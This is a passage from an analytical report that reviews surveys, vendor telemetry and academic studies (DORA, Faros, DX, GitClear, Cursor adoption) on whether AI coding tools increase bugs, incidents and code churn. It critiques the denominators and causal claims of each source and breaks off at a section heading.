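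If the J-curve applies to stability, the harm should fade with experience. The surveys offer little support for this so far, since instability still rose with AI use in mid-2025, when half of AI users had at least 16 months of experience. The J-curve could still hold if companies adapt more slowly than individuals, or if each new kind of tool starts another dip, but the second possibility would make the prediction very hard to refute. DORA could check whether the link with instability is weaker among experienced users, because it asked respondents how many months they had used AI at work.

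A 2026 annual survey would also help. As of late June 2026, the latest annual report on DORA's publications list was from 2025. DORA's last two annual reports came out in September and October, so a 2026 report may have been published since.

More recent survey results from JetBrains cover the automated pipelines that build, test and release code. Pogorelec reported in October 2026 that teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slowed their reviews and made reliability hard to assess. They were also concerned about tracking which changes AI had made and debugging the problems it introduced. Of the organizations surveyed, 48.8% used AI for at least one pipeline-related task, but only 8% ran AI-powered steps directly within a build or test. A product marketing manager at JetBrains said teams mostly used AI around the pipeline, to review code, write or fix tests, and diagnose failed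 builds.

The JetBrains concern about slower reviews seems to contradict DORA's 2024 finding, but both could be true. Developers in 2024 mostly used chatbots and code completion, while teams in 2026 had coding agents that could generate far more code to review. The surveys also differ in that DORA asked everyone how long reviews took and compared heavy AI users with light ones, while the JetBrains concern came from teams that already used AI.

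Pogorelec does not say how many people responded or what share raised each concern. JetBrains' July invitation to the survey, *The State of CI/CD 2026 Survey Is Now Open* (2026), reports that it usually has hundreds of participants. The invitation appeared on the blog of TeamCity, a pipeline product that JetBrains sells, so JetBrains customers may be overrepresented. The survey supports the view that reviewers are under pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that more faults reach users, because the published findings include no failure rates.

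### What one-time surveys can establish about cause

DORA's researchers have described their 2024 result with varying confidence. A heading in their report reads "AI is hurting delivery performance," but Harvey and DeBellis (2024) wrote only that AI adoption "may negatively impact" it in *Highlights from the 10th DORA report*. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

DORA uses a test for causation that it credits to the philosopher John Stuart Mill. To say that AI use causes instability, researchers have to show that the two vary together, that AI use came first, and that nothing else explains the link. A one-time survey can show that they vary together, but not which came first. For example, a team whose releases keep failing might turn to AI to diagnose and repair them. A difficult deadline could also increase both AI use and failures without either causing the other.

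To support its assumption that heavy AI users tend to work in teams of heavy users, DORA simulated two countries with average heights of 5'6" and 6'2". When it picked one person at random from each country, the person from the taller country was taller in 97.2% of 1,000 tries. But the eight-inch gap between the averages is very large, about 2.7 times the three-inch standard deviation within each country. With a gap of only 0.2 standard deviations, the person from the taller country would be taller just 56% of the time. DORA concedes that smaller differences could mislead.

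Using individuals' AI use to represent their team's is more likely to hide a link with stability than to create one. If some light users work on teams that rely heavily on AI, and some heavy users on teams that don't, the two groups of teams will look more alike than they are. The true link could therefore be stronger than estimated. In 2025, DORA asked people how much their whole team relied on AI, which would better match the stability of a shared application, but it built its adoption score from answers about individuals.

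Self-reported failure rates may also be inaccurate, because a manager may not know how many releases needed a repair and developers may forget small failures. If such errors are unrelated to AI use, they mostly add noise. They could create a false link between AI use and failures if heavy AI users remember failures better, perhaps because they are watching a new tool closely. The 2025 DORA report itself cites a trial in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

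DORA found a link between AI adoption and instability in two samples a year apart, using the same failure questions and two different measures of adoption, while the link between adoption and throughput changed direction. This is good evidence that, up to mid-2025, people who used AI more tended to work on less stable software. The surveys don't show how many extra releases failed or whether AI was the reason. Surveying the same teams repeatedly could show whether stability falls after a team's AI use rises or was already falling.

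## Bugs and incidents in company data

Company records avoid one weakness of DORA's surveys because bug tickets and outage logs don't depend on developers' memories. Several firms that sell measurement tools to software managers have published figures from their customers' records. Uplevel studied early users of GitHub Copilot, Faros studied teams using a wider range of tools, and DX tracked failed releases into the summer of 2026. Their headline results range from a 9% rise in bugs per developer to more than three times as many incidents per change. These two figures have different denominators, which matters because changing the denominator can turn a rise in bugs into a fall.

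### Copilot users in early 2024

Uplevel's *Can Generative AI Improve Developer Productivity?* covers 351 developers with access to Copilot, then mainly a code-completion tool with a chat window, and 434 without it. The developers worked for several large companies, and the two groups had similar roles, working days and numbers of changes. Uplevel compared January to April 2023, before the first group got access, with the same months of 2024, so seasonal patterns should not distort the result. It reported a 41% rise in the bug rate, which, judging by how Uplevel framed the question elsewhere, is the share of changes with bugs. Uplevel gave no starting level, so the share could have risen from 5% to 7% or from 20% to 28%.

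Uplevel had data on two groups over two periods, so it could have used difference-in-differences, but the 41% does not seem to come from that calculation. In BetaNews' *How useful is GenAI in software development?*, an Uplevel analyst described it as an increase in the group that got Copilot. If bugs also became more common among the other developers, part of the 41% is not due to Copilot. Uplevel's overtime figures show how much the comparison group can matter. Sustained work outside normal hours fell 17% among developers with Copilot, but it fell more, by almost 28%, among those without.

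More code probably doesn't explain the 41% increase, because Uplevel found no meaningful shift in how many changes developers merged, how complex they were or how many included tests. If those measures are sound, the study favors the view that AI-assisted code was worse. The number of merged changes is weaker evidence than the other two measures, though, because the comparison group resembled the Copilot group on it both before and after Copilot arrived. If Uplevel selected developers for that resemblance, it was unlikely to find that Copilot users merged more.

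Copilot did not report individual use, so Uplevel also knew only who had access to it. Developers who ignored the tool would have diluted any effect. All the developers came from a handful of companies, and a troubled project at one of them could have raised the bug rate for many Copilot users at once. Uplevel described the results in its report as observational and "not causal." It was less careful in its press release, *New Study Suggests Impact is 'Meh' to Date* (Lang, 2024), where it said that these tools "actually increase bug rates."

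### Bugs per developer, per change and per line

Faros's first study came out in July 2025. According to *Lab vs. Reality*, it covered 1,255 teams and more than 10,000 developers for up to two years. The teams used tools including Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Windsurf. As teams used more AI, developers completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more changes. The average change was 154% larger, and bugs per developer rose 9%.

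These figures come from Faros's telemetry, not DORA's survey, though people often credit them to DORA. The mistake is easy to make because Faros put the figures in an article about DORA's 2025 report, at one point directly after a sentence on what DORA recommends.

The 9% looks like a small decline in quality, but developers were also merging nearly twice as many changes. Dividing one figure by the other gives bugs per change:

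1.09 ÷ 1.98 = 0.55

On this calculation, bugs per change fell by about 45%. In the 2026 study, bugs per developer rose 54% while merged changes per developer rose only 16.2%, so bugs per change rose by about a third (1.54 ÷ 1.162 = 1.33). But the average change was 51.3% larger, so bugs per line changed fell by about 12% (1.33 ÷ 1.513 = 0.88).

The same division works for the other units of output that Faros measured. In this table, only the first row gives Faros's own figures.

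| Bugs per | 2025 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | +9% | +54% |
| Completed task | −10% | +15% |
| Merged change | −45% | +33% |
| Completed large feature (an "epic") | no figure | −7% |
| Line changed | −78% | −12% |

A manager could use the 2026 column to argue that quality got worse (more bugs per change) or slightly better (fewer bugs per large feature). The first row probably matters most to people who use the software. If a company's staff stays the same size and bugs per developer rise by 54%, users may well run into more bugs, however much code the developers wrote.

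Dividing averages like this gives only a rough indication. Suppose two teams each start with 10 changes and 10 bugs. Both end up with 20 bugs, but one now merges 40 changes while the other still merges 10. Bugs per change halved at the first team and doubled at the second, an average rise of 25%. Dividing the averages would instead show a 20% fall, because bugs doubled while changes grew by an average of 150%.

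For 2026, Faros also measured bugs per change directly and found a rise of 28.7%, close to the 33% calculated by division. With the direct figure, the estimated fall in bugs per line changed is about 15% instead of 12%.

The 78% fall in bugs per line in 2025 is too large to credit to better code. One likely reason for it is that many bug reports concern old code. For example, a team might merge 100 changes a quarter and receive 100 bug reports, 40 about the new changes and 60 about code from earlier years. If it doubles its output and the new code is as faulty as before, it will receive 140 reports for 200 changes, so bugs per change will fall by 30% even though the code is no better. Bugs also take time to surface, so a quarter with a burst of new code looks better at first than it will later.

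Faros's measure of change size could also bias the 2026 result in the other direction, because it counts deleted lines as well as added ones. Faros found that the ratio of deleted to added lines had risen to 9.6 times its earlier level. If a team used to delete 10 lines for every 100 it added, it would now delete 96. An average change that was once 100 lines long, with about 91 of them new, would now be 151 lines long, with only 77 of them new. With bugs per change up 28.7%, bugs per new line would have risen by about 52%. If the team had started with just one deletion per 100 added lines, bugs per new line would have fallen by about 8%. Faros does not give the starting ratio, so its data can't show whether new code became more or less buggy per line.

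### From 9% to 54%

Faros's two bug figures, 9% and 54%, are each the increase it found between low and high AI use in one set of teams. Neither shows how many bugs those teams had. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* mistakenly treats them as defect rates, stating that the rate per developer had gone "from 9% to 54%."

The two studies also cover different sets of teams, as Faros warns. The second has about twice as many developers and more than three times as many teams. Some companies may be in both, but Faros doesn't say how many. When Faros calls the jump in bugs "a concerning acceleration," it is comparing different mixes of companies. Growth in merged changes also fell from 98% to 16.2% between the two studies. Faros suspects that poor code had slowed code review, but the different mix of companies could also have caused much of the drop.

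AI use changed substantially between the studies. Developers accepted 60% of the code that AI tools produced, up from 20%. Faros attributes this rise largely to agent modes that apply edits directly. The share of teams in which more than half of developers used AI every week rose from 50% to 80%. AI agents reviewed a quarter of changes, up from none. The worse result in 2026 could therefore reflect heavier use of AI, agents that write more code with less supervision, weaker review or differences between the companies studied.

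Faros had no comparison group of non-adopters. It published only measures that had data from at least six companies and a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so a quality measure that stayed flat as AI use grew would probably have gone unreported.

### The incident figure

The 2026 study reports that incidents per merged change rose 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level, and describes this as a more than threefold rise in the probability that a merged change leads to an incident. Faros' *Frequently Asked Questions* corrects that description, saying the figure is "a ratio, not a probability." One change can be linked to several incidents, and an incident need not come from the latest merge. Ardan Labs' *AI-Generated Code Quality* (2026), from a software training and consulting company, also notes that the measure does not attribute each incident to a particular change.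 If a team merges half as many changes in a quarter while its cloud provider has the usual number of outages, the ratio will rise even though the changes didn't cause the outages.

The 242.7% rise in incidents per merged change also fits poorly with other figures in the same report. Monthly incidents rose 57.9%, and merged changes per developer rose 16.2%. If the number of developers stayed about the same, incidents per change should have risen by about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162 = 1.36). A 242.7% rise would require the number of merged changes to have fallen by more than half. For bugs, the same calculation came within a few percentage points of the direct measurement.

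Averaging might explain the mismatch. Faros calculated a percentage change for each team, and a few teams that started with almost no incidents can dominate an average of percentages. Suppose one team goes from 1 incident per 100 changes to 7, while another stays at 20. The average increase is 300%, but if both teams merge the same number of changes as before, total incidents rise by only 29%. Faros excluded outliers, which should limit this problem, but it doesn't give its cutoff. The two incident measures may also cover different companies, since each needed data from only six.

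Incidents per changed line more than doubled based on the 242.7% figure (3.427 ÷ 1.513 = 2.27), but fell by about 10% based on the monthly figure, assuming a steady number of developers. The monthly figure is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on how teams divide their work into changes, though a growing company would have more incidents anyway.

Incidents could still have grown faster than bugs. The average change touched 59.7% more files, so a mistake could affect more of a system at once. Companies may also have improved their monitoring, or started logging smaller disruptions, during the two years that Faros studied. Faros advises managers to compare monthly incidents with lines changed and to record bug severity, but its own report gives neither figure.

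Faros has a commercial interest in its view that companies should fix the problem at the point where AI generates the code. Its report recommends giving coding agents more context about a company's code, and in September 2026, about six months after the analysis, Faros introduced a platform that chooses AI models and supplies agents with context. The diagnosis may be right, but the bug and incident counts do not establish it, because a list of incidents does not show the difference between faults that reviewers missed and faults that more reviewers would have caught.

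### Failure rates at DX's customers

The most recent figures come from DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026), which covers more than 500 companies from April to June 2026, with some trends going back to mid-2025. By the second quarter of 2026, AI was writing 52.7% of the code, up from 24% in the last quarter of 2025, so these results reflect much heavier AI use than Uplevel's. DX acknowledges that its sample leans toward companies that already invest in measuring their developers' work.

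DX had earlier found almost no average change in failure rates, but companies differed widely, and those differences seem to have grown. For the first quarter of 2026, DX's *AI Impact Report* (2026) described some companies, in a sample of more than 400, whose change failure rates had swung by 2 percentage points, which it called a 50% increase in defects. In the next quarter, a few companies had swings of about 3 points. Justin Reock, DX's deputy chief technology officer, said in DX's podcast episode *AI in engineering* (2026) that companies had always differed in this way but never by so much.

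The "50% increase in defects" assumes that a company starts at DX's industry benchmark of 4% and rises to 6%. For a company that started at 8%, the same rise of two percentage points would be a 25% increase. DX's percentages count rollbacks and failed releases, and one bad release can contain several defects or none, for example when a wrong setting forces a rollback.

Chance could account for some of the swings. If a company makes 200 releases a quarter and has a true failure rate of 4%, random variation alone would typically move its measured rate by about two points from one quarter to the next. With 2,000 releases, the typical movement would be about 0.6 points. DX also added about 100 companies between the two reports, and a larger group is likely to contain more extreme cases. To establish that AI amplifies good and bad practices, as Reock suggests, DX would need to show that the same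 companies stay at the extremes and that their earlier practices predicted which extreme they reached.

DX can no longer compare users with non-users, because nearly all developers at its customers use AI, but it can still examine what happened as the share of AI-written code grew. If AI-written code were twice as likely as human code to cause a failed release, raising its share from 24% to 52.7% would raise the overall failure rate by about 23%, taking a typical company from 4% to 4.9%. That increase should be visible in an average over 500 companies, though it could easily disappear among the separate lines on DX's chart. Brian Houck, a scientist at DX, rejected the idea that AI as a whole drives failure rates either up or down. However, better testing or faster review could have offset worse code over the same months, leaving the average flat.

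DX asks developers how often they feel comfortable modifying their code, and how often they trust that a change they release won't break anything. The two answers used to move together, but DX now finds that comfort is improving while trust declines. An AI assistant can explain and edit unfamiliar code, so a developer may find the code easy to change without understanding it well enough to predict what the edit will do. Houck suspected that developers' sense of ownership was changing as well.

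Falling confidence is a warning sign of escaped defects, but it doesn't measure how many there are. Developers could be more nervous because AI-written code is worse, or because they are releasing larger changes. The average change at DX's customers grew about 71%, from 42 lines to 72. Ratings of software quality stayed roughly flat overall, but dipped at mid-sized companies and rose at large ones. Houck said ratings at large companies may have risen because developers there thought so poorly of the code to begin with.

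### Comparing changes of the same size

Together, the studies give some evidence that teams using more AI have more bugs and incidents in total, but they do not settle whether AI-assisted code is worse line for line. Uplevel's study provides the most direct evidence of worse code, because the amount of work hardly changed, but it gives no bug figure for the comparison group and covers tools from early 2024. Faros's bug figures are consistent with better code, worse code or no difference, depending on the denominator and on how many of the changed lines were new.

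Faros also found that the share of tickets reopened after being marked complete rose 12.6%, which gives modest support to the critics. More work does not by itself raise a share, so the increase suggests that developers more often considered work finished when it was not. But tickets may also have grown larger, as changes did, and a larger task has more parts that can be left incomplete.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, claimed in December 2025 that AI-written changes had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written ones. This comparison avoids the problem of comparing different periods, but it still counts issues per change. If the AI-written changes were 51.3% larger, like the changes in Faros's 2026 data, they would have only about 12% more issues per line. Developers can also fix flagged issues before release, so the figure doesn't measure escaped defects. The claim may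 still be right, but CodeRabbit benefits if managers conclude that AI-written code needs more review.

Faros and DX both have data that could help separate the effect of change size from that of code quality. Faros says it plans to examine whether the rise in bugs and incidents persists after adjusting for the size of changes. Houck said on the podcast that he had studied how size affects code review but had not extended that analysis to failure rates. To compare AI-assisted changes with others of the same size, either company would also have to trace each bug to the change that introduced it.

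## Code rewritten or left flawed after merging

Researchers can trace some of what happens to code after merging through a project's version history, which records every later edit to each line. They have used these histories to see how soon developers rewrite new code and how long its flaws remain.

### Churned, copied and moved lines

GitClear sorts each changed line by what the developer did to it. A moved line is one the developer cut and pasted, unaltered, into another file or function, usually while reorganizing code so that other parts of the program can use it. A copied line appears in more than one file or function within the same commit. GitClear counts churn separately, using its two-week window.

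In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) applied these definitions to 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023, about two-thirds of them from companies and the rest from open-source projects. They projected that churn would reach 7.1% in 2024, roughly double its 2021 level of 3.6%.

That projection had little support. Harding and Kloster asked GPT-4 to fit a quadratic curve to the churn figures for 2022 and 2023, but infinitely many such curves pass through two points. The result, 7.09%, is what a straight line would give. Churn rose by 1.56 percentage points in 2023, from 3.97% to 5.53%, and the projection adds the same increase again.

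The next annual report, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), added measured figures for 2024. Maric reports that copied lines had reached 12.3% of changes. Bowley (2025), in *Gitclear’s latest report indicates GenAI is having a negative impact on code*, adds that moved lines had fallen below 10%. The software vendor Larridin puts churn for 2024 at about 5.7%, well below the projection. GitClear's later *3 Ways to Sabotage Your Code with AI* (2025), based on 116 million lines, put churn for 2025 at 5.1%.

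| Year of the changes | Churn | Copied | Moved | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% | January 2024 |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 24.8% | January 2024 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% | January 2024 |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.9% | January 2024 |
| 2024, projected | 7.1% | 11.6% | 13.4% | January 2024 |
| 2024, measured | about 5.7% | 12.3% | under 10% | 2025 |
| 2022, newer figures | 3.3% | 9.6% | 20.6% | October 2025 |
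| 2025 | 5.1% | 16.9% | 6.9% | October 2025 |

GitClear's two figures for churn in 2022 differ, so its sample or method must have changed. The fall from 5.5% in 2023 to 5.1% in 2025 is therefore not evidence of an improvement. Within the October 2025 figures, churn rose by about half in three years. Larridin gives 7.1% as the measured churn for 2025, which contradicts GitClear's figure for that year but matches GitClear's earlier projection for 2024.

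GitClear's newest report covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication was up 81% and moved code was down 70%. William Harding, GitClear's chief executive, said churn had risen "only somewhat." The 2024 projection therefore overestimated churn and underestimated both the growth in copying and the decline in reuse.

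### Does churn mean defects?

Harding and Kloster described churn as code that was incomplete or wrong when its author pushed it, and they expected it to raise DORA's change failure rate in 2024. DORA later linked AI use with less stable releases, but it compared people within one year, which doesn't test whether failures rose along with churn.

The yearly figures also cover all code, whether people or AI wrote it. Harding and Kloster reported a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use. But they had only four yearly figures for churn, and they guessed that no developers used Copilot before 2022, 5% to 10% did in 2022 and 30% did in 2023. Almost anything that grew over those years would correlate with churn. For example, the number of repositories in GitClear's sample grew from 497 to 1,294, and its correlation with churn is 0.94.

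AI-written code would also have had to be very unstable to cause the whole rise in churn. If people kept churning their own code at the 2022 rate and AI wrote 10% of the changed lines in 2023, developers would have had to churn about 20% of the AI-written lines to bring the overall rate to 5.5%. If AI wrote 30% of the lines, the rate for AI-written lines would be about 9%, which is more plausible. The decline in moved code is harder to attribute to AI, at least in the early years. The share of moved lines fell by about 17% in each of 2022 and 2023, even though Harding and Kloster guess that Copilot use had at least tripled.

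Only 20% of the lines developers modified in 2024 were more than a month old, down from 30% in 2020, which Bowley considers a further sign of trouble. The age of revised code is largely another measure of churn, although Harding and Kloster had treated it as independent evidence of declining quality. Their raw counts show that developers revised 18% more old lines in 2023 than in 2022, though the 2023 sample had 30% more repositories. The share of old lines fell because revisions to lines less than two weeks old grew by 71%.

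By late 2025, GitClear could measure each developer's AI use directly. *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) used records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code that covered 2,172 developer-weeks. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, compared with 9 for non-users. They also produced about 4.2 times as much by GitClear's measures of output, so they churned a little over twice as much for the same output (9.4 ÷ 4.2 = 2.2).

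This comparison is better evidence than the yearly trend, but the two groups differed. Harding thinks the heavy users included more senior engineers and more people at startups, where plans and prototypes change quickly whoever writes the code. The heavy users' output had grown by only about 25% in a year, so most of the gap in output probably existed before they began using AI heavily. The same could be true of the gap in churn.

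Differences in how often developers commit code may also matter. Regular AI users made 22.5 commits a week, against 4.3 for non-users. A developer who pushes three versions of a function instead of only the last adds churn to the history, even if the final function is the same. Some of the extra churn could therefore be drafts that used to stay on a developer's own computer. Harding accepts that churn is not an "unalloyed signal of bad code," and he left its relation to defect rates for later research.

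Copied code can lead to later defects in a more obvious way, because a developer may fix a bug in one copy and miss the others. But Harding and Kloster included test code in their counts, and they acknowledged that tests probably affect the amount of copying. Regular AI users wrote about four times as much test code as non-users. If part of the growth in copying is in tests, it does less harm than it would appear from the totals.

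LeadDev reports that GitClear found a 47% increase in code that suppresses errors, for example by catching any failure and carrying on. Of GitClear's findings, this one bears most directly on escaped defects. Suppose a shop's program cannot load a customer's discount and silently continues without it. Nothing crashes and no alert goes off, but the customer pays too much. Code like this could reduce the failures that a team sees while increasing the number of wrong results.

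### Flaws in AI-authored commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 302,579 commits made with Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 public GitHub repositories, nearly all from mid-2025 to March 2026. It included only commits with an explicit sign of AI authorship, such as a coding agent's account name or a line crediting an AI tool as co-author.

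For each commit, the researchers ran the same static-analysis tools on the affected files just before and just after the change. They attributed an issue to the commit if it appeared only afterwards and was on a line the commit had changed. They left out tests and documentation.

| Type of issue | Number introduced | Share of issues | Share of commits that introduced one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor structure ("code smells") | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
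| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | 100% | 9.1% |

About 91% of the commits introduced none of the nearly half a million issues. The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of more than 17 each. Of these issues, 82% were references to undefined names. One missing definition can trigger a warning at every line that uses the name, so the number of separate mistakes is probably much lower.

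However, poor structure can hide faults. The most common issue, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error the same way, which is close to what GitClear calls error masking. For example, in the open-source project ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote a block that ignored any failure to load a data file. The project fixed it within hours.

AI-authored commits also removed 439,817 structural issues from existing code, slightly more than they added. But they added more correctness issues than they removed, and about 1.5 security issues for every one they removed. These counts may overstate AI's fixes a little, because Liu and colleagues treated any issue that disappeared as fixed, even if the commit had just deleted the code around it.

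Of the 464,900 issues that could be tracked, 22.7% were still in the latest version of their repository. Age made little difference, with 21.3% remaining from the last three months and 22.8% from more than nine months earlier. If developers fixed these issues steadily, a smaller share of the older group should have remained. It looks as though most issues that disappear do so early and the rest tend to stay, although the older commits also came from earlier tools and a different mix of projects.

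The true share still present may be higher. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand, and the accuracy rates they report imply that 9 of the 54 issues their software had marked as gone were still there, while 6 of the 45 it had marked as present were not. Applying those error rates to the whole set gives:

0.227 × (39 ÷ 45) + 0.773 × (9 ÷ 54) ≈ 0.33

The one-third figure is a rough estimate because the hand check was so small. Liu and colleagues also counted an issue as resolved if someone deleted or rewrote the whole file, so a resolved issue isn't necessarily one that anyone noticed. They collected commits from every branch of a project, so some of the resolved issues may come from work that nobody merged.

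In the popular open-source project Firecrawl, Devin wrote a call that used an undefined variable, so the program would fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer removed the fault 42 days later, too late for GitClear to count the repair as churn.

Liu and colleagues did not compare the AI-authored commits with human ones because, they argue, unlabeled commits may also contain AI-written code, which would make a human baseline unreliable. That is a fair reason, but without a baseline the study cannot show that AI-authored code is worse than other code or that its flaws last longer. Introducing an issue in 9.1% of commits would be an improvement if the human rate were 15%, but a marked decline if it were 4%. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier research in which structural flaws in human-written code lingered for a long time too.

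### Agents and people compared

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) includes human changes for comparison. It covers 37,623 pull requests from 2,807 public repositories between December 2024 and July 2025, of which coding agents opened 33,596 and people opened 4,027. Kraishan took the 26,283 that had merged and had a usable history, and followed them for 90 days, looking for later edits and for commits that undid the work.

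| Author | Merged changes followed | Undone within 90 days | Median lines in a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would readily explain, and in opposite directions. The pooled rate for the five agents, about 7.7%, makes agents look much safer than people only because Codex supplied three-quarters of the merged agent changes. Other measures also varied by agent. Kraishan found signs of a password or key written directly into the code in 3.3% of Claude Code's changes and 0.5% of Codex's, compared with 2.2% of people's. An average for "AI code" therefore depends heavily on which agents are in the sample.

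This doesn't show that Codex writes better code than Devin, because users chose which agent to give each task and Kraishan had no record of how difficult the tasks were. The comparison with people is similarly limited. All the human changes came from 810 repositories that agents also worked in, but those repositories account for at most 9,750 of the agent changes. At least 58% of the merged agent changes therefore came from projects with no human changes in the sample, and some of those projects may seldom undo changes.

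The measure of undone work is also imprecise. Kraishan searched later commits to each change's most-edited file for messages that read like a reversal, but describes no check that the commit reversed that particular change. In a frequently edited file, the measure could count a reversal of someone else's work. It would also miss a bad change that a developer rewrote without mentioning a reversal in the commit message.

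Kraishan concludes that no agent's changes needed more follow-up work per line than people's, and that the feared surge in churn had not appeared within 90 days. Claude Code's changes had a median of 0.5 follow-up commits per 100 changed lines, against 5.3 for people's. But Claude Code's typical change was more than nine times as long, so the same number of follow-up commits per change would produce nearly all of that difference. Per change, Claude Code's had negligibly less follow-up than people's. That is still evidence against a heavy repair burden, at least for agents from the first half of 2025 in fairly popular open-source projects.

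### Tracing repairs to their source

Most follow-up edits are not bug fixes, so a better method is to trace each bug fix back to the commit that introduced the fault. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged agent changes with 2,275 human ones from popular Python projects, using data up to November 2025. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce a bug as the human ones, or less likely, and most differences were not statistically significant.

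This is the most direct evidence from public repositories that agents' merged changes are not unusually buggy. It is not fully independent of Kraishan's result, because both studies drew on AIDev, a collection of agent pull requests. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, and an equal bug rate on easier work could still mean that the agents were less reliable.

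A repair can prove that a defect got through review, and tracing the repair back shows which change introduced the defect. But repairs reveal only the defects that somebody found. Suppose a set of 100 agent changes and a set of 100 human changes each contain ten hidden defects. If maintainers distrust the agents and check their code more closely, they might find eight defects in the agent changes and five in the human ones, and the agents would appear to have introduced 60% more defects. If the agents' code suppresses errors, maintainers might find only three of its defects, and the agents would appear better than people. A low repair count is most reassuring for code that many people have used for months, because they have had time to run into its faults.

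A bug fix does not by itself show that users encountered the bug. The fix may follow a customer complaint or a test that failed before release. To count escaped defects, researchers would have to match each fix with the report that prompted it and the date of the first release that contained the bug.

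## Whether AI tools are the cause

Bugs, warnings and rewritten code can all increase for other reasons after a team adopts AI. Studies of agents' commits and pull requests could not show whether AI was the cause, because they did not compare adopting projects with similar projects that did not adopt AI. Two studies that made this comparison found more warnings and more complex code after adoption. Randomized trials have mostly found no clear harm, but they tested older tools and measured quality differently.

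### Comparing adopters with similar projects

Teams don't adopt AI tools at random. A project may adopt one because it is growing quickly, has attracted new contributors or is about to rebuild a large part of its software, and any of these would add warnings even without AI.

Difference-in-differences deals with this by using similar projects to estimate what would have happened without the tool. Here are the static-analysis warnings in two invented projects:

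| | Six months before | At adoption | Six months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project that adopts an AI tool | 167 | 200 | 300 |
| Similar project that does not | 150 | 180 | 216 |

The other project's warnings rose 20% after the adoption date, so the adopter's would probably have risen from 200 to 240 without the tool. They rose to 300, so the tool's estimated effect is a 25% increase (300 ÷ 240). The adopter's total increase of 50% and its 39% gap with the other project (300 ÷ 216) don't measure the tool's effect.

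That estimate is right only if warnings in both projects would have kept growing at the same rate without the tool. The first column supports this assumption, since warnings grew by about 20% in both projects in the six months before adoption. But suppose the adopter had started with 150 warnings. Its count would then have grown by a third in those six months, and the same growth over the next six would have taken it to about 267 without the tool. The tool's effect would be about 12%, half the original estimate.

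### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study the code editor Cursor. It is the Carnegie Mellon study that Bowley cited as evidence that quality had not recovered. The researchers searched GitHub for the configuration files that control how Cursor works in a project, and treated the appearance of the first such file as the start of adoption. They kept 806 projects that had at least 10 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors. Cursor was changing over this period, and an agent became its default mode in February 2025.

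To find comparison projects, He and colleagues estimated how likely other GitHub projects were to adopt Cursor in a given month. They based the estimate on each project's age and recent activity, including six months of monthly history, because activity may be rising in one project and falling in another that is equally busy. They then matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language, which gave them 1,380 matches.

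The matching was imperfect. Adopters averaged 1,076 pull requests before adoption and their matches only 266, though a few very large projects inflate such averages. The gap matters less if it is stable, and the researchers found no significant difference in trends between the two groups in the months before adoption.

The study followed the projects until August 2025. In the first month, adopters added several times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. Both gains disappeared after two months. Over the whole period, there were 30.3% more warnings than expected and complexity was 41.6% higher, and neither came back down. The complexity score measures how hard code is to follow. It rises with every branch and loop, especially when one is inside another.

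Warnings and complexity are totals for the whole codebase, which partly explains why they stayed high. If developers write a lot of code in two months and then stop using Cursor, the totals stay high as long as that code remains in the codebase. The lasting increases therefore don't show that new code was still getting worse half a year later.

These results also don't show that Cursor's code had more flaws per line. When the researchers controlled for a project's size, the lines it added and its warnings a month earlier, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. They conclude that faster growth accounts for much of the increase in warnings, as people who blame volume would expect, but that code written with Cursor is also inherently more complex. Growth may not account for all the extra warnings, though, because the model behind the 30.3% figure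 already adjusts for project size.

In a sample from the adopters, new warnings rose from about 132 to 244 per project per month. More than half of the increase concerned naming, leftover code, complexity and style rather than wrong behavior. Likely logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 a month and security problems from 1.8 to 3.8, together about 4% of the increase. The sample was incomplete and had no comparison group, so it is better evidence of the kinds of warnings that appeared than of what caused them.

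The main quality results also depend on which version of difference-in-differences is used. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two others. An older one gave smaller increases, of 18% for warnings and 26% for complexity. The other estimates the effect separately for each group of projects that adopted in the same month, then averages the results. It gave a 10% fall in warnings and a 4% fall in complexity, neither of which was statistically significant.

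He and colleagues suggest that the monthly groups were too small for this last method to detect a real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the method's 95% range for warnings, judging by its standard error, is about −30% to +14%, which excludes the 30.3% increase in the main result. The main method also adjusts for changes after adoption, such as growth in the codebase, while this one adjusts only for what projects were like beforehand. Adjusting for later changes can remove other influences, but it is risky when the tool itself causes some of those changes. He and colleagues could not resolve the disagreement, and they advise caution about their findings on quality. All three methods show that adopters added more code.

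### Why the gain in speed faded

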